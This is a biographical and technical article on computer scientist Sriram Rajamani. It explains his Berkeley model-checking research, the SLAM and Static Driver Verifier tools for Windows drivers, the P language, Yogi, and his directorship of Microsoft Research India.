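# Sriram Rajamani: His Career from Model Checking at Berkeley to Microsoft Research India

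## Education, career and the Berkeley research on verifying hardware

Sriram K. Rajamani is an Indian computer scientist and a Corporate Vice President at Microsoft Research. His field is formal verification, the use of mathematics to show that a system meets a precise statement of what it should do. His doctoral research at Berkeley was about proving chip designs correct, but he is best known for making formal verification work on ordinary commercial software. With his Microsoft colleague Thomas Ball, he built SLAM, a checker that finds errors in Windows device drivers, the code through which an operating system controls hardware such as a printer. Rajamani later ran Microsoft's research lab in Bangalore for almost eight years, and since June 2024 he has worked on AI tools for large software teams.

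### Career and honors

Rajamani studied computer science at the College of Engineering, Guindy, in Chennai, and graduated in 1991. He recalled on the Microsoft Research Podcast (2020) that most of his class left for the United States to study. He took a master's degree at the University of Virginia, then spent a few years in industry writing telecommunications software and electronic design automation software, which engineers use to design chips. He told Roach, in *Sriram Rajamani squashed bugs on road to leadership role in Microsoft's India research lab* (2016), that he had seen how hard it was to build reliable programs and had started comparing them with bridges: "Bridges don't fall down all the time. Why is that?" Part of the answer was that civil engineers check a design with mathematical models before they build it. He asked Berkeley researchers in formal methods for advice, liked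 what they were doing, and left his job to join them.

He received his PhD from Berkeley in 1999 for a thesis titled *New Directions in Refinement Checking*, advised by Thomas A. Henzinger, according to his entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project. The same year he joined Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, where he met Ball and later headed a group called Software Productivity Tools.

Rajamani probably moved to India in late 2005, a few months after the Bangalore lab opened. He gave that date to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019), and it is more specific than Roach's date of 2006. He built up a programming languages group at the lab and rose to assistant managing director. He succeeded Chandu Thekkath as managing director on August 1, 2016 (WinBuzzer, 2016), and held the post until June 2024, when Venkat Padmanabhan took over.

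Rajamani was a Distinguished Scientist by March 2019, when ACM interviewed him, and still had that title in January 2020. Microsoft Research now lists him as Corporate Vice President but gives no date for the promotion, which presumably came after January 2020.

Most of Rajamani's honors are for his work on software. In 2011 he and Ball shared the Computer-Aided Verification (CAV) Award for SLAM and Static Driver Verifier, the Microsoft product that includes SLAM. The citation credits them with a checker that "successfully demonstrated computer-aided verification techniques on real programs". ACM elected him a Fellow in 2015 "for contributions to software analysis and defect detection". The Indian National Academy of Engineering made him a Fellow in 2016, and Guindy named him a Distinguished Alumnus in 2020. His Microsoft page lists no IEEE fellowship, and whether he holds one is unconfirmed.

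### Model checking

The Berkeley research is in model checking, a branch of formal verification. A model checker automatically searches all the states a system can reach, and either confirms that a property holds or returns a run that breaks it.

For example, a crossing might have two traffic lights, North and East, each either red or green. Two true-or-false variables describe the system, so it has four states. On every tick of a clock, a green light may stay green or turn red, and a red light may turn green if the other light is red. These permitted moves are the transitions. Both lights start red, and the property to check is that they are never green together.

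The rule can let both lights turn green at once, although it looks safe. A model checker starts from the state where both lights are red and works out every state that one tick can produce. It reaches all four states, including the one with two greens, because each light can change when the other is red and both can change on the same tick. The checker returns the two-state run from both red to both green as a counterexample, which shows the designer the mistake.

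One repair is to add a third variable that records whose turn it is. A light may go green only on its turn, and when it goes back to red, the turn passes to the other light. Of the eight conceivable states, the search reaches four, none with two greens, and every transition from those four leads to another of them. The property therefore holds for runs of any length. Testing could not establish this, because it covers only the runs somebody tried.

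Model checking gets harder as designs grow, because each extra true-or-false variable doubles the number of conceivable states. Thirty variables give 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. Researchers call this the state explosion problem. Combining components has the same effect, because each state of one component can be paired with each state of the others. Symbolic methods reduce the problem by storing a formula that describes a whole set of states, so the checker need not list them one at a time. Even with these methods, Shaz Qadeer put the practical limit at 50 to 100 variables in his 1999 thesis, *Algorithms and Methodology for Scalable Model Checking*. Qadeer was another of Henzinger's doctoral students, and much of the thesis describes joint work with Rajamani. A single processor on the chip they eventually verified had about 800 variables.

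Qadeer sorts the remedies into two groups. Better search algorithms run automatically but don't scale well enough. Splitting a design into parts and checking each one scales much better, but an expert has to do the splitting, which Qadeer calls "somewhat of a black art". Most of Rajamani's Berkeley papers with Henzinger and Qadeer are attempts to turn the second approach into a method others could follow.

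### Refinement

"Never both green" is a single property, but a processor's specification is often more natural to write as a second design, much simpler than the real one. The task is then to check whether the implementation refines the specification, meaning that the specification allows every behavior of the implementation.

Formally, a system moves in rounds, and its variables take new values in each round. Some variables are observable from outside and others are private. A trace is the sequence of observable values over a run. An implementation P refines a specification Q, written P ⪯ Q, if every trace of P, restricted to Q's observable variables, is also a trace of Q. P need not produce every trace that Q allows.

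*You Assume, We Guarantee* (1998), by Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, uses a small processor as an example. In the specification, the processor executes each instruction in one round by reading the registers, computing, and storing the result. It may also decline an instruction at any time by raising a "stall" signal. The implementation is a three-stage pipeline that fetches operands, computes, and writes back in successive rounds, so several instructions are in progress at once. An instruction may need a result that has not yet reached the registers, so the pipeline has extra circuitry, called forwarding logic, that picks up such results early. The pipeline stalls only in particular situations, which is consistent with the specification because it allows a stall at any time.

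Checking this directly takes a lot of computation, partly because the specification has private variables. The checker has access only to the outputs, so it would have to examine every hidden state that could have produced them. In the Berkeley method, a person writes a "witness", a small extra module that computes the specification's private variables from what the implementation is doing. The check then becomes a step-by-step comparison with nothing hidden, and the computation needed grows only in proportion to the two state spaces. For a big design, the implementation's own state space is still far too large.

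### The assume-guarantee rule

Suppose the implementation consists of two components running side by side, P₁ ‖ P₂, and the specification also has two parts, Q₁ ‖ Q₂. Trying to prove P₁ ⪯ Q₁ and P₂ ⪯ Q₂ separately usually fails, because engineers design a component for the neighbors it will actually have, but a separate proof requires it to handle any input.

Qadeer gives the example of a sender that transmits a message to a receiver and waits for an acknowledgment. If an acknowledgment arrives when the sender isn't waiting for one, the specified sender ignores it, but the implemented sender enters an error state and may then do anything. So the implemented sender, taken alone, does not refine its specification. The implemented receiver has a matching flaw when messages arrive too early. Neither flaw matters when the two run together, because a correct receiver never sends a stray acknowledgment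 and a correct sender never sends a message too early.

The assume-guarantee rule captures this. For two components it is:

If P₁ ‖ Q₂ ⪯ Q₁ and Q₁ ‖ P₂ ⪯ Q₂, then P₁ ‖ P₂ ⪯ Q₁ ‖ Q₂.

The method pairs each component with its neighbor's specification, so no single search has to include both of the large components, P₁ and P₂.

Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (2000) call this argument circular in *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning*, because it shows that the first component is correct assuming the second is, and the second assuming the first. The argument is still valid, by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose the real pair did break the specification, and consider the first round in which that happened. In every earlier round both components had kept to their specifications, so P₁ had received only inputs that Q₂ could have sent. The first check shows that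 P₁ then behaves correctly for one more round, and the second check shows the same for P₂. There is therefore no first bad round, so the pair never breaks the specification.

The rule can fail when components depend on each other within the same instant. Suppose P₁ copies y into x while P₂ simultaneously copies x into y. Q₁ requires that x is always 0, and Q₂ requires that y is always 0. Both checks pass, because each variable is 0 if the other is. Yet when the two components run together, both variables can stay at 1 forever. The induction fails because each component relies on what the other is doing now rather than on what it has done so far. Reactive modules, the language the Berkeley group used for its designs, forbids such a pair because dependencies within a single round may not form a loop. If each copy takes one round and both variables start at 0, the rule applies and correctly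 concludes that both stay at 0.

Namjoshi and Trefler showed in 2000 that several circular rules of this kind, though sound, are incomplete, meaning that they cannot prove some true facts about a combined system. The two researchers also offered a complete circular rule.

Rajamani and his co-authors took the rule from a 1996 paper by Rajeev Alur and Henzinger, and wrote that the individual pieces of their method were not new. They contributed a disciplined way of using the pieces, and the pipeline example shows why one was needed. They first checked the pipeline's output module against its specification, and the check failed because nothing constrained the module's inputs. They added the module that supplied those inputs, but it had unconstrained inputs of its own, so they had to keep adding modules. The check succeeded only once they had included the entire pipeline, so starting with a single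 module had saved nothing.

They solved this by adding what they called abstraction modules to the specification. These are short descriptions of what an internal signal should be. For example, the forwarding logic searches several places for an operand, while its abstraction module just sets the operand to the value in the specification's register. That one line can replace the circuitry in the other checks, and a separate check shows that the circuitry conforms to it.

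They reported two larger cases, a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable channel and a circuit for Tomasulo's algorithm, which a processor uses to execute instructions out of order. The protocol had 110 state variables and the circuit had 67, and attempts to check either one whole failed. When they split the work into smaller checks, all of them succeeded, and the largest involved 75 variables for the protocol and 35 for the circuit. A person still had to devise every witness and abstraction module.

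### Mocha and the VGI chip

The group built these ideas into a model checker called Mocha, developed jointly with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Stony Brook. Rajamani was one of the six authors who introduced it in 1998. Mocha kept a design's division into modules so that it could use the structure the engineers had already put there, whereas most model checkers of the day flattened the design into one large graph of states. *MOCHA*, by Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, also describes how users could simulate a design by playing against the tool and check whether a module can reach a goal however its surroundings behave.

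The big test was VGI, a Berkeley image-processing chip with 96 processors and roughly six million transistors. Sixty-four of the processors were identical compute processors, each with about 30,000 logic gates, that passed data to one another through queues. Henzinger, Liu and colleagues worked on the chip while its designers were still doing their own conventional checks, and described the work in *Formal specification and verification of a dataflow processor array* (1999).

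The chip had no formal specification at first. The designers had English prose and elaborate timing diagrams, so a significant part of the effort went into writing down what the chip was meant to do. The resulting specification described the programmer's view, in which each instruction happens in one step and data leaves a queue in the order it arrived. The real chip, however, did part of its work while the clock signal was high and part while it was low, so it took two rounds for every one in the specification. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1999), in *Assume-guarantee refinement between different time scales*, extended the rule to cover this difference. The checker samples the implementation only when the clock is low, and a separate check deals with the timing of signals in between.

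The rule first reduced the problem from a network of compute processors, connected in any way, to single processors in 128 possible configurations. One processor had 800 state variables and was still too large to verify directly, so the team wrote abstraction modules for five of its internal signals and split the job into about 35 smaller proofs. For nearly all of these, they could also reduce the data from 16 bits to one, because circuitry that only moves data treats every bit alike. None of the finished proofs took more than a few minutes on a workstation of the time.

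They found several bugs that the designers had not known about, and Qadeer describes three:

- If one processor wrote two values in a row into a queue, and the receiver waited a cycle and then read twice, the second read gave a wrong value.
- Under a certain pattern of stalls, the pipeline failed to stop when it should have, and an instruction was lost.
- Four sends and four reads, interleaved in one particular order with a stall at one precise moment, destroyed a result before it could leave the processor. The counterexample was ten steps long.

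A tester would have been very unlikely to find the third bug by chance. The team found all three through a single proof about the output queue. They first based their abstraction modules on the chip's own signal definitions, but those definitions were wrong, so the proof kept failing. They then ignored the circuit, wrote down what the signals would have to do for the queue to work, redesigned the logic to match, and checked the new version with Mocha.

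The abstract of the time-scales paper somewhat overstates the result when it claims a successful verification of the six-million-transistor chip. The work covered the 64 compute processors and the communication between them, but not the other 32 processors. In his thesis, Qadeer gives the detailed proof for one configuration and acknowledges that one of its lemmas, on whether the arithmetic circuitry computes the right results, was unfinished. He thought existing methods for that kind of circuit could handle it. The researchers did finish verifying the control logic, where the bugs were, which took several people a few months.

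## Checking Windows drivers with Thomas Ball

Microsoft set up the Programmer Productivity Research Center, run by Amitabh Srivastava, in March 1999 to build tools that would improve its own software. Rajamani recalled on the Microsoft Research Podcast that Srivastava and a colleague, Jim Larus, recruited him to find out whether formal methods for hardware could work on software. Rajamani joined a group that Larus had founded, which also included Ball.

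Ball had spent six years at Bell Labs and knew compilers and program analysis, which works out facts about a program from its text. In his lectures *Software Model Checking*, he explains why his background and Rajamani's fitted together. Model checking is automatic, but it needs a model, which a person usually has to write. Program analysis works directly on code, but its designer decides in advance which information to keep. The lectures add a third method, automatic theorem proving, which can handle unbounded numbers but needs a person to supply facts about each loop. Ball and Rajamani spent about two months at the end of 1999 discussing how to combine these methods, and by January 2000 they had a technical report with the basic design of SLAM.

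### Why drivers

Most Windows drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a mistake in one can crash the whole machine. Rajamani told ACM that Microsoft's data traced many Windows crashes to drivers, not to the operating system. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) puts the share at 85% of Windows XP crashes, a figure taken from research on Nooks, a system for isolating faulty drivers. The paper also explains that testers miss these bugs because a driver that misuses a kernel function rarely fails at once. It leaves the system in an inconsistent state, and the crash comes later.

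Drivers also suited the method. According to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004), drivers were usually under 100,000 lines of C, and most of their rules concerned the order of calls and depended little on data. They all used the same kernel interface, so one rule could apply to many drivers. At Berkeley, by contrast, the team had put a lot of work into a specification for a single chip.

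### How SLAM works

One rule concerns spinlocks, which stop two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once. A driver must acquire and release a spinlock in strict alternation. Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, work through a piece of code that looks like this in outline:

```
if (x > 0)  acquire the lock
copy some data
if (x > 0)  release the lock
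```

The code is correct. Nothing changes x in between, so the driver either acquires and releases the lock or does neither.

Before SLAM can check the rule, somebody has to write it down in SLAM's C-like language for rules. There, the rule is a state machine with two states, Unlocked and Locked. Acquiring the lock moves the machine to Locked, and releasing it moves the machine back. Acquiring a locked lock or releasing an unlocked one is an error.

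SLAM then adds the state machine to the driver's code, so that each call to acquire or release also updates the state. The resulting instrumented program reaches a special error state exactly when the driver breaks the rule, so SLAM now has to check whether any run can reach that state.

The C program has far too many states for a model checker to search directly, so SLAM builds a Boolean program, which keeps the branches, loops and procedure calls but has only true-or-false variables. Each variable records whether some condition on the original data, called a predicate, is true. The first version uses only predicates from the rule, and here there is just one, "the lock is locked":

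```
if (*)  { if (locked) error;      locked := true  }
skip
if (*)  { if (not locked) error;  locked := false }
```

The asterisks mean the program may take either branch, because no variable tracks x. The code that copies the data has become "skip", which does nothing.

Next, SLAM's model checker, Bebop, searches every state the Boolean program can reach. The two free choices give four paths. Taking both branches or neither is fine. Taking only the first leaves the lock held at the end, which this simplified rule does not forbid. Taking only the second releases a lock the driver never acquired, so Bebop returns that path as an error.

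The path may not be possible in the real driver, so SLAM follows it through the C code and collects the conditions an input would have to meet. In this case x > 0 has to be false at the first branch and true at the second:

¬(x > 0) ∧ (x > 0)

A theorem prover shows that no value of x satisfies this, so the error is a false alarm. If a value had satisfied it, SLAM would have reported a bug and shown the path.

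SLAM also uses the contradiction to find the predicate the Boolean program was missing, x > 0. It adds this predicate and builds a new version, in which both asterisks become tests of the same variable. Only two of the four paths remain, and neither reaches the error, so the driver passes.

The same refinement loop can find less obvious facts. In *Automatically Validating Temporal Safety Properties of Interfaces*, Ball and Rajamani (2001) apply it to code from a real driver. The code acquires a lock at the top of a loop. If it finds a request to process, it releases the lock and adds one to a packet counter. The loop repeats if the counter has changed, and the driver releases the lock after the loop ends. The first Boolean program allowed the driver to repeat the loop without releasing the lock, and so to acquire it twice. SLAM rejected that path and added one predicate, that the counter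 equals its old value. The next search showed that at the end of every pass, either the lock is held and the loop is about to stop, or the lock is free and the loop will repeat. A person would normally have to supply this kind of fact to a theorem prover.

Researchers call the loop counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. The earliest account of building and refining simplified models that Ball, Levin and Rajamani know of is a 1994 book by Robert Kurshan, and Graf and Saïdi introduced the technique of replacing data with predicates. Edmund Clarke and colleagues named the loop and automated it for hardware, working independently of the SLAM project and at the same time. SLAM's contribution was to automate the whole loop for programs in an ordinary language such as C, which has pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and procedures that can call themselves without limit.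 This was a big change for Rajamani from Berkeley, where a person had to devise every abstraction module.

### What a pass proves

Every run of the instrumented program is also a run of the Boolean program, whichever predicates SLAM has chosen. The Boolean program may have extra runs, which cause the false alarms. But if none of its runs reaches the error, no run of the instrumented program can either, so a pass covers every path. The Berkeley work on refinement used the same reasoning, and here the Boolean program is the more permissive description.

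The proof still covers only the program as SLAM models it. For example, SLAM assumes that adding a number to a pointer gives another pointer to the same object, which is not always true in C. The checker can also have bugs. While building a new version of the engine, Ball, Bounimova and colleagues found that the old one sometimes ruled out too many behaviors and so passed code it had not verified (*SLAM2*, 2010).

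The loop may also never end. Each refinement is meant to remove at least the false alarm that prompted it, but a C program can have infinitely many states, and there may always be another false alarm. If a program has a loop that counts upward, SLAM might add the predicates i = 1, i = 2, i = 3 and so on forever. No method can settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable. In practice, SLAM can also get stuck because the approximations it uses to build the Boolean program faster sometimes let the same false alarm come back. Microsoft therefore set a time limit, and a check that hits it produces neither a proof nor a bug.

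### From research tool to product

Ball and Rajamani built the first version of SLAM in 2000 with three summer interns. They asked Bob Rinne, who managed several of the Windows driver teams, for a real bug to test it on. Rinne gave them one in the floppy disk driver. On one path through the code, the driver reported that a request was pending but had not marked it as pending. SLAM found the bug on March 9, 2001. That summer, two interns used the tool to find two previously unknown bugs in sample drivers.

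Bill Gates reviewed the project in March 2002. In a speech the next month, quoted on Microsoft Research's *SLAM* (2001) project page, he called software verification "the Holy Grail of computer science" and said Microsoft was building tools that could verify drivers. But at that point only a few experts could use SLAM productively.

The Windows division hired two verification specialists that summer, Byron Cook and Vladimir Levin, to help turn it into a product, Static Driver Verifier (SDV). Ball and colleagues describe that autumn under the heading "Descent into Chaos". The prototype was fragile, the project had no testers, and nobody had agreed on how to measure success. Things improved once the team agreed on written criteria, including that no more than one in four error reports could be false. At a conference for driver developers in November 2003, almost every attendee found at least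 one bug in their own code with SDV. By early 2004, six people in the Windows division were working on it full time, and Ball and Rajamani had become consultants.

Much of the work lay outside the SLAM engine. A driver is not a complete program, because Windows calls into it at many points and it calls Windows functions. Windows is too big to include in the search, so SDV has a simplified model of it. One part of the model, the harness, calls the driver in the ways Windows might. The other part is a set of stubs, short replacements for the Windows functions. For example, the stub for a function that allocates a hardware resource simply returns either success or failure, and SLAM explores both, including the failures that testers find hard to trigger on purpose.

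The rules were also hard to write. The team began with advice from driver experts, tried each rule on drivers with planted bugs and then on real ones, and corrected it when it raised false alarms. A senior manager remarked, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." In 2007 the team wrote guidelines and handed the job to two software engineers whose backgrounds were far from formal verification. Summer interns soon joined them, and every one produced rules that found real bugs. SDV 2.0, released with Windows 7 in 2009, had more than 210 rules. Verification experts had written only 60 of them, and engineers and interns had written the others or adapted them from earlier drafts.

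Microsoft was also designing a simpler driver interface, the Windows Driver Framework (WDF), and the SDV team wrote the rules for it during the design. If a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface. Rajamani later took this idea further with P, a language for designing software that is easier to verify from the start.

Finally, scripts connected everything to the tools developers already used. A developer only had to supply the driver's ordinary build script, and SDV found the source files, ran the checks and displayed the path to any error.

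### Results

In 2006, Ball and colleagues reported running SDV on 126 drivers for the older interface, the Windows Driver Model (WDM), with more than 60 rules. They checked some of the reported errors with the drivers' developers, who agreed that 75% to 80% were real. The team traced all the false errors it saw to mistakes in the rules or in the model of Windows.

SDV 2.0 did better. Ball, Levin and Rajamani write that 90% of the defects it reported in WDM drivers were real, as were 98% of those in WDF drivers. It gave no result on 3.5% of WDM checks and 0.04% of WDF checks. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran it on its own drivers and on the sample drivers it gives to outside developers. SDV found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers that all the other tools had already checked. Microsoft fixed every bug SDV found in its own drivers.

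It was also fast enough for regular use. In one trial, the team checked 100 drivers against 80 rules, for a total of 8,000 runs. The drivers totaled 450,000 lines, and the largest had about 30,000. The trial took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, with a limit of 20 minutes per run, and over 97% of the runs ended in a pass or a bug.

Much of the improvement came from the new engine, SLAM2. On a set of 69 drivers, Ball and colleagues found that it cut false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for WDM. The 4% is not comparable with the 10% of reported defects that were false, because it appears to be a share of all checks, most of which find no defect, and it includes the checks that gave no result. Rajamani was in India by then and is not one of the SLAM2 paper's four authors.

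The same paper compares SLAM2 with Yogi, another Microsoft checker. SLAM2 found 18 real defects that Yogi missed, but missed two that Yogi found.

All these figures are Microsoft's own, and the company had no reliable data on the bugs SDV found in other companies' drivers. That is a serious gap, because the team wrote in 2004 that those drivers mattered most for the stability of Windows. Rajamani told ACM that the project "substantially improved Windows reliability". It probably did help, since Microsoft fixed so many bugs, but the published results do not measure crashes.

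### Limits and influence

SLAM works on programs of tens of thousands of lines but not hundreds of thousands. It does best with rules about the order of calls. In practice it can't prove properties that depend on the shape of heap data, such as linked lists that a program builds in memory as it runs. It also handles only sequential programs, which do one thing at a time, although real drivers often do several. Qadeer, Rajamani's collaborator at Berkeley, partly got around this with Dinghao Wu by translating a concurrent program into a sequential one that SLAM could check. Their translation covered only runs with up to two switches between activities.

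SDV also checks only whether a driver follows the kernel's rules. A printer driver could pass every check and still print the wrong page.

Several later checkers grew out of the project. Rupak Majumdar, one of the first interns, went back to Berkeley and started BLAST with colleagues who included Henzinger, Rajamani's former advisor. BLAST used the same loop but saved work by reusing parts of the simplified model from one round to the next. At Carnegie Mellon, another intern, Sagar Chaki, started MAGIC, which extended the ideas to concurrent programs whose parts exchange messages. Other researchers adapted the loop to heap data and to proving that a program eventually stops. Bloem still gives SLAM a week of a university course on verification (*SLAM*, 2026).

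### Replacement by CodeQL

Microsoft has since retired SDV. Its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, published before Windows 11 version 24H2 came out, names CodeQL as the main replacement. CodeQL treats a program's code as a database, which developers query for particular patterns or behaviors. Microsoft said it switched because a dedicated team at GitHub maintains CodeQL, it works on more kinds of driver projects, and outside developers can write their own queries. However, CodeQL can't use SDV's rules directly, and Microsoft acknowledged that it did not yet match SDV's range of checks.

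Few of the developers who replied to Microsoft on a driver forum were sorry to lose SDV. Several said it had become hard to run, and one said it had been finding less and less. Another blamed Microsoft for neglecting a decent set of tools until they were barely usable.

CodeQL is now part of driver certification. In July 2025, *Announcing Updated Static Analysis Requirement for Windows Driver Certification* (Eze, 2025) extended the requirement to software drivers such as antivirus and anti-cheat programs. Under Microsoft's 2026 instructions, *Run CodeQL Analysis on Windows Driver Code*, a driver that fails a "must-fix" query can't be certified. Developers must also run the "must-run" queries, but a failure there doesn't block certification because some of them can give false alarms. A clean result means that no query found a problem, which is generally weaker than SLAM's proof that no path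 breaks a rule.

Microsoft says in *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* that SDV is "no longer supported", but on a page about CodeQL it promises continued support "on older products". Developers can still run SDV by downloading the driver kit for Windows 11 version 22H2, but newer kits do not include it.

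## Research and leadership at Microsoft Research India

SLAM looked for bugs in existing drivers. After moving to Bangalore, Rajamani wanted to know how to write a driver so that it would be better "by construction", as he explained on the Microsoft Research Podcast.

### "Software Is More Than Code"

He had made the case for this in a five-page essay, *Software Is More Than Code* (Rajamani, 2007), which divides development into gathering requirements, design, implementation, testing and deployment. He thought tools for implementation and testing had improved enormously over the previous decade, mainly because of static analysis, in which tools such as SLAM find errors without running the program.

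Some static analysis tools, such as Microsoft's PREfix, skip many paths through a program, but PREfix and a related tool had still found useful errors in tens of millions of lines of Windows code. Others, including SLAM, cover every path. The basic search takes little computation, about 500,000 steps for a rule with five states and a program of 100,000 lines.

None of these tools dealt with what Rajamani considered the biggest problem, the gap between what people want from a program and what its code specifies. An insurance expert knows what insurance software should do, but nothing in a million lines of code shows which parts meet which requirement. He compared searching for the right part to looking for a lost cat in New York without a map or street signs. Only the senior developers and architects know how the parts fit together, and they keep most of that knowledge in their heads.

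He proposed expanding the definition of software to include the requirements, the main design decisions and a full description of how the components interact, as well as the code. He wanted tools to link these to the code and keep them up to date as it changes, and universities to teach students to work this way.

Rajamani didn't propose a notation or tool for this purpose or estimate the cost. These omissions matter because companies already produce design documents, which go out of date when nobody revises them. The P language avoids this problem for one kind of program by generating code directly from the design.

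### The P language

A device driver has to react to events, such as a user unplugging a device or the computer going to sleep. Engineers often plan this code as a set of state machines and then write it in C, where the plan is hard to see among the details. While developing Windows 8, the USB team decided to make the state machines themselves the program. *P* (Desai, Gupta and colleagues, 2013) describes the resulting language. Rajamani and Qadeer were two of the paper's six authors.

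A P program is a collection of state machines that send each other events. Each machine keeps incoming events in a queue, and the programmer specifies how it should treat them in each state. Desai and colleagues use an elevator as an example. While the door is opening, the elevator machine does the following:

- It ignores another request to open the door.
- It defers a request to close the door, which stays in the queue for a later state.
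- It moves to the "opened" state when an event arrives confirming that the door is open.

If any other event can arrive in that state, the checker reports an error, so programmers have to decide what to do about events they might otherwise forget. Deferral keeps this manageable, because a machine that had to handle every event immediately would need far too many states. Since a programmer could simply defer everything, P also forbids deferring an event forever, but in 2013 the authors had not yet automated that check.

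To check the elevator, the programmer also has to describe the user, the door and the timer. These descriptions are called ghost machines, and they can make arbitrary choices. For example, a closing door may or may not hit an object, and the checker tries both possibilities. Ghost machines serve the same purpose as SDV's model of Windows, but programmers write them in P, and the compiler leaves them out of the finished driver.

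The checker also has to try different orders of events. If four machines are ready to run at each of 20 points, there are 4²⁰ possible schedules, or about 1.1 trillion. P's checker starts with the order that follows cause and effect, so when one machine sends an event to another, the receiver runs next. It then tries other schedules by making machines wait, up to a fixed number of delays. In tests on faulty versions of three small programs, two delays were enough to find the bugs, while covering every state took about 12 delays. A search with few delays is good at finding bugs, but it can miss bugs that need more delays, so it does not prove their absence as a SLAM pass does.

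The compiler then turns the design into C. The researchers wrote two drivers for a simple device with a switch and a light, one with P and one directly in C. The P version took about 150 lines of P and 1,720 lines of C, compared with about 6,000 lines for the C version. Both drivers handled an event in 4 milliseconds on average.

The main test was the USB hub driver in Windows 8, which detects devices and manages the ports they plug into. It receives events from Windows, the hardware and other drivers in no fixed order, sometimes from faulty devices or while the computer is powering down. The largest state machine had 1,919 states and 4,238 transitions. With variables, queues and ghost machines included, the checker explored 1.2 million states in five and a half hours. Over the whole project, the checking tools helped the team find and fix more than 300 bugs, most of them caused by events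 arriving in states where nobody had expected them.

The new driver was 30% faster than the old one at recognizing and setting up a device, and it had far fewer timing problems. P probably accounts for only part of the speedup, because the old driver often stopped to wait and the new design avoided this. But the team reported that its earlier attempts to write such drivers without P had been too unreliable. The team had little data on crashes, since the driver had been public for only about a month. It had also restricted some of the ghost machines to keep the search manageable, so the checks did not cover everything the driver's surroundings might do.

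P's best-known users are now at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which has developed the language since 2019. Many engineers there had struggled with TLA+, an older specification language that looks more like mathematics than code. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) lists the teams behind S3 storage, the DynamoDB and Aurora databases, and EC2 computing among P's users. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a read straight after a write always returns the new data, and P helped the team remove several design bugs early. Aurora engineers used models in P and TLA+ to work out how to cut a database commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5. *Case Studies* (p-org), from the open-source project behind P, also describes how a team found three bugs in a protocol for updating small connected devices.

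These engineers generally use P to model a design, then write the production code separately in a language such as Rust or Java. The code can then drift from the model, which is the problem in Rajamani's essay. In 2023 the P team at AWS built PObserve, which compares logs from a running system with the P model to catch behavior the model doesn't allow. p-org now also offers PeasyAI, an AI tool that drafts P models from design documents.

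### Yogi and cloud security

Rajamani also kept working on checkers for finished code. With Aditya Nori, who joined his group soon after the lab opened, he developed Yogi, which combines SLAM's kind of proof with testing. When Yogi's simplified model of a program contains a path to an error, Yogi tries to generate a test that gets further along the path than any earlier test. If it can't, it refines the model to rule the path out. *The Yogi Project* (Nori, Rajamani and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial on 69 drivers with 85 rules. Yogi took about 32 hours, compared with over 69 for SLAM, and gave a result on 129 checks where SLAM had run out of time or memory. Nori and Rajamani then worked with Patrice Godefroid and Sai Deep Tetali on SMASH, an algorithm that stores facts for reuse about what each procedure can never do and what it definitely can do. It uses each kind of fact to avoid pointless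 searches for the other. *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, 2010) reports that on the same number of drivers and rules, SMASH took 44 hours and timed out on 9 checks, while a similar method without the stored facts took 117 hours and timed out on 61. Microsoft Research now lists Yogi as a finished project.

The cloud-security work dealt with programs that handle secrets on somebody else's computer. Some processors can set aside a protected region of memory, called an enclave, that even the operating system can't read. But a bug in the program inside can still leak the secrets. In *Moat*, Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues (2015) built a tool to check for such leaks, assuming an attacker who can change everything outside the enclave after every instruction. Moat tracked secrets in such detail that it could handle only a few hundred instructions. The next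 version, developed with Manuel Costa of Microsoft's Cambridge lab, checked a simpler property, that data leaves the enclave only through an encrypted channel. In *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions*, Sinha, Costa and colleagues (2016) tested it on six programs of up to 155 kilobytes. Of roughly 24,000 checks, 45 timed out and four gave false alarms. The checker works on the final machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust the small encryption library, which the team had not yet verified. The method also doesn't cover leaks through timing or power use.

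### Directing the lab

Rajamani turned down the director's job when Microsoft first offered it because he had too many technical projects under way. He accepted the second time, in 2016. After that, he spent much of his time on other people's research, as he said on the Microsoft Research Podcast, but continued some of his own on programming languages and machine learning.

The lab had four areas of research:

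- **Algorithms** covered the mathematics behind data science, cryptography and machine learning.
- **Machine learning and AI** included extreme classification, which sorts items into millions of categories. Manik Varma started this field at the lab.
- **Systems** ranged from programming languages and networks to security and privacy. Saikat Guha's DataMap, for example, helped Microsoft keep track of how it used personal data.
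- **Technology for Emerging Markets** studied how technology could help with problems such as poor health care and illiteracy.

Rajamani said the lab had "meandered around" and settled on these areas over 15 years. Many projects needed several kinds of expertise. To run machine learning on a chip costing a few dollars, for instance, the lab needed mathematicians to work out whether it was possible, compiler writers to make the software fit, and specialists in human-computer interaction to decide what it was good for. By 2021 the lab had regrouped its work into five themes that cut across the four areas. Rajamani told Microsoft Research (2021) that it now deployed most of what it built. One such project, Sankie, uses records of coding and testing to make engineers more productive. It resembles an idea from an earlier talk, *Verification, Testing and Statistics*, in which Rajamani (2009) suggested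 analyzing bug databases and version histories as well as code.

Rajamani's main difficulty was a shortage of researchers. India had plenty of strong undergraduates but trained too few PhDs to support a large research community. The lab therefore recruited PhDs worldwide, many of them Indians living abroad. He reasoned that with so many Indians overseas, the lab could do well even if only ten good candidates a year wanted to return.

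The lab's research fellow program took on new graduates as apprentices for one or two years before they started a PhD. In 2020 Rajamani estimated that about 500 people had completed it. Most went on to study in Europe or the United States, so in the short run the program sent talent out of India. He said many had since finished their PhDs and returned, but he gave no figure. By 2021 he thought the supply of talent within India was improving, and the lab had hired many people who earned their PhDs there.

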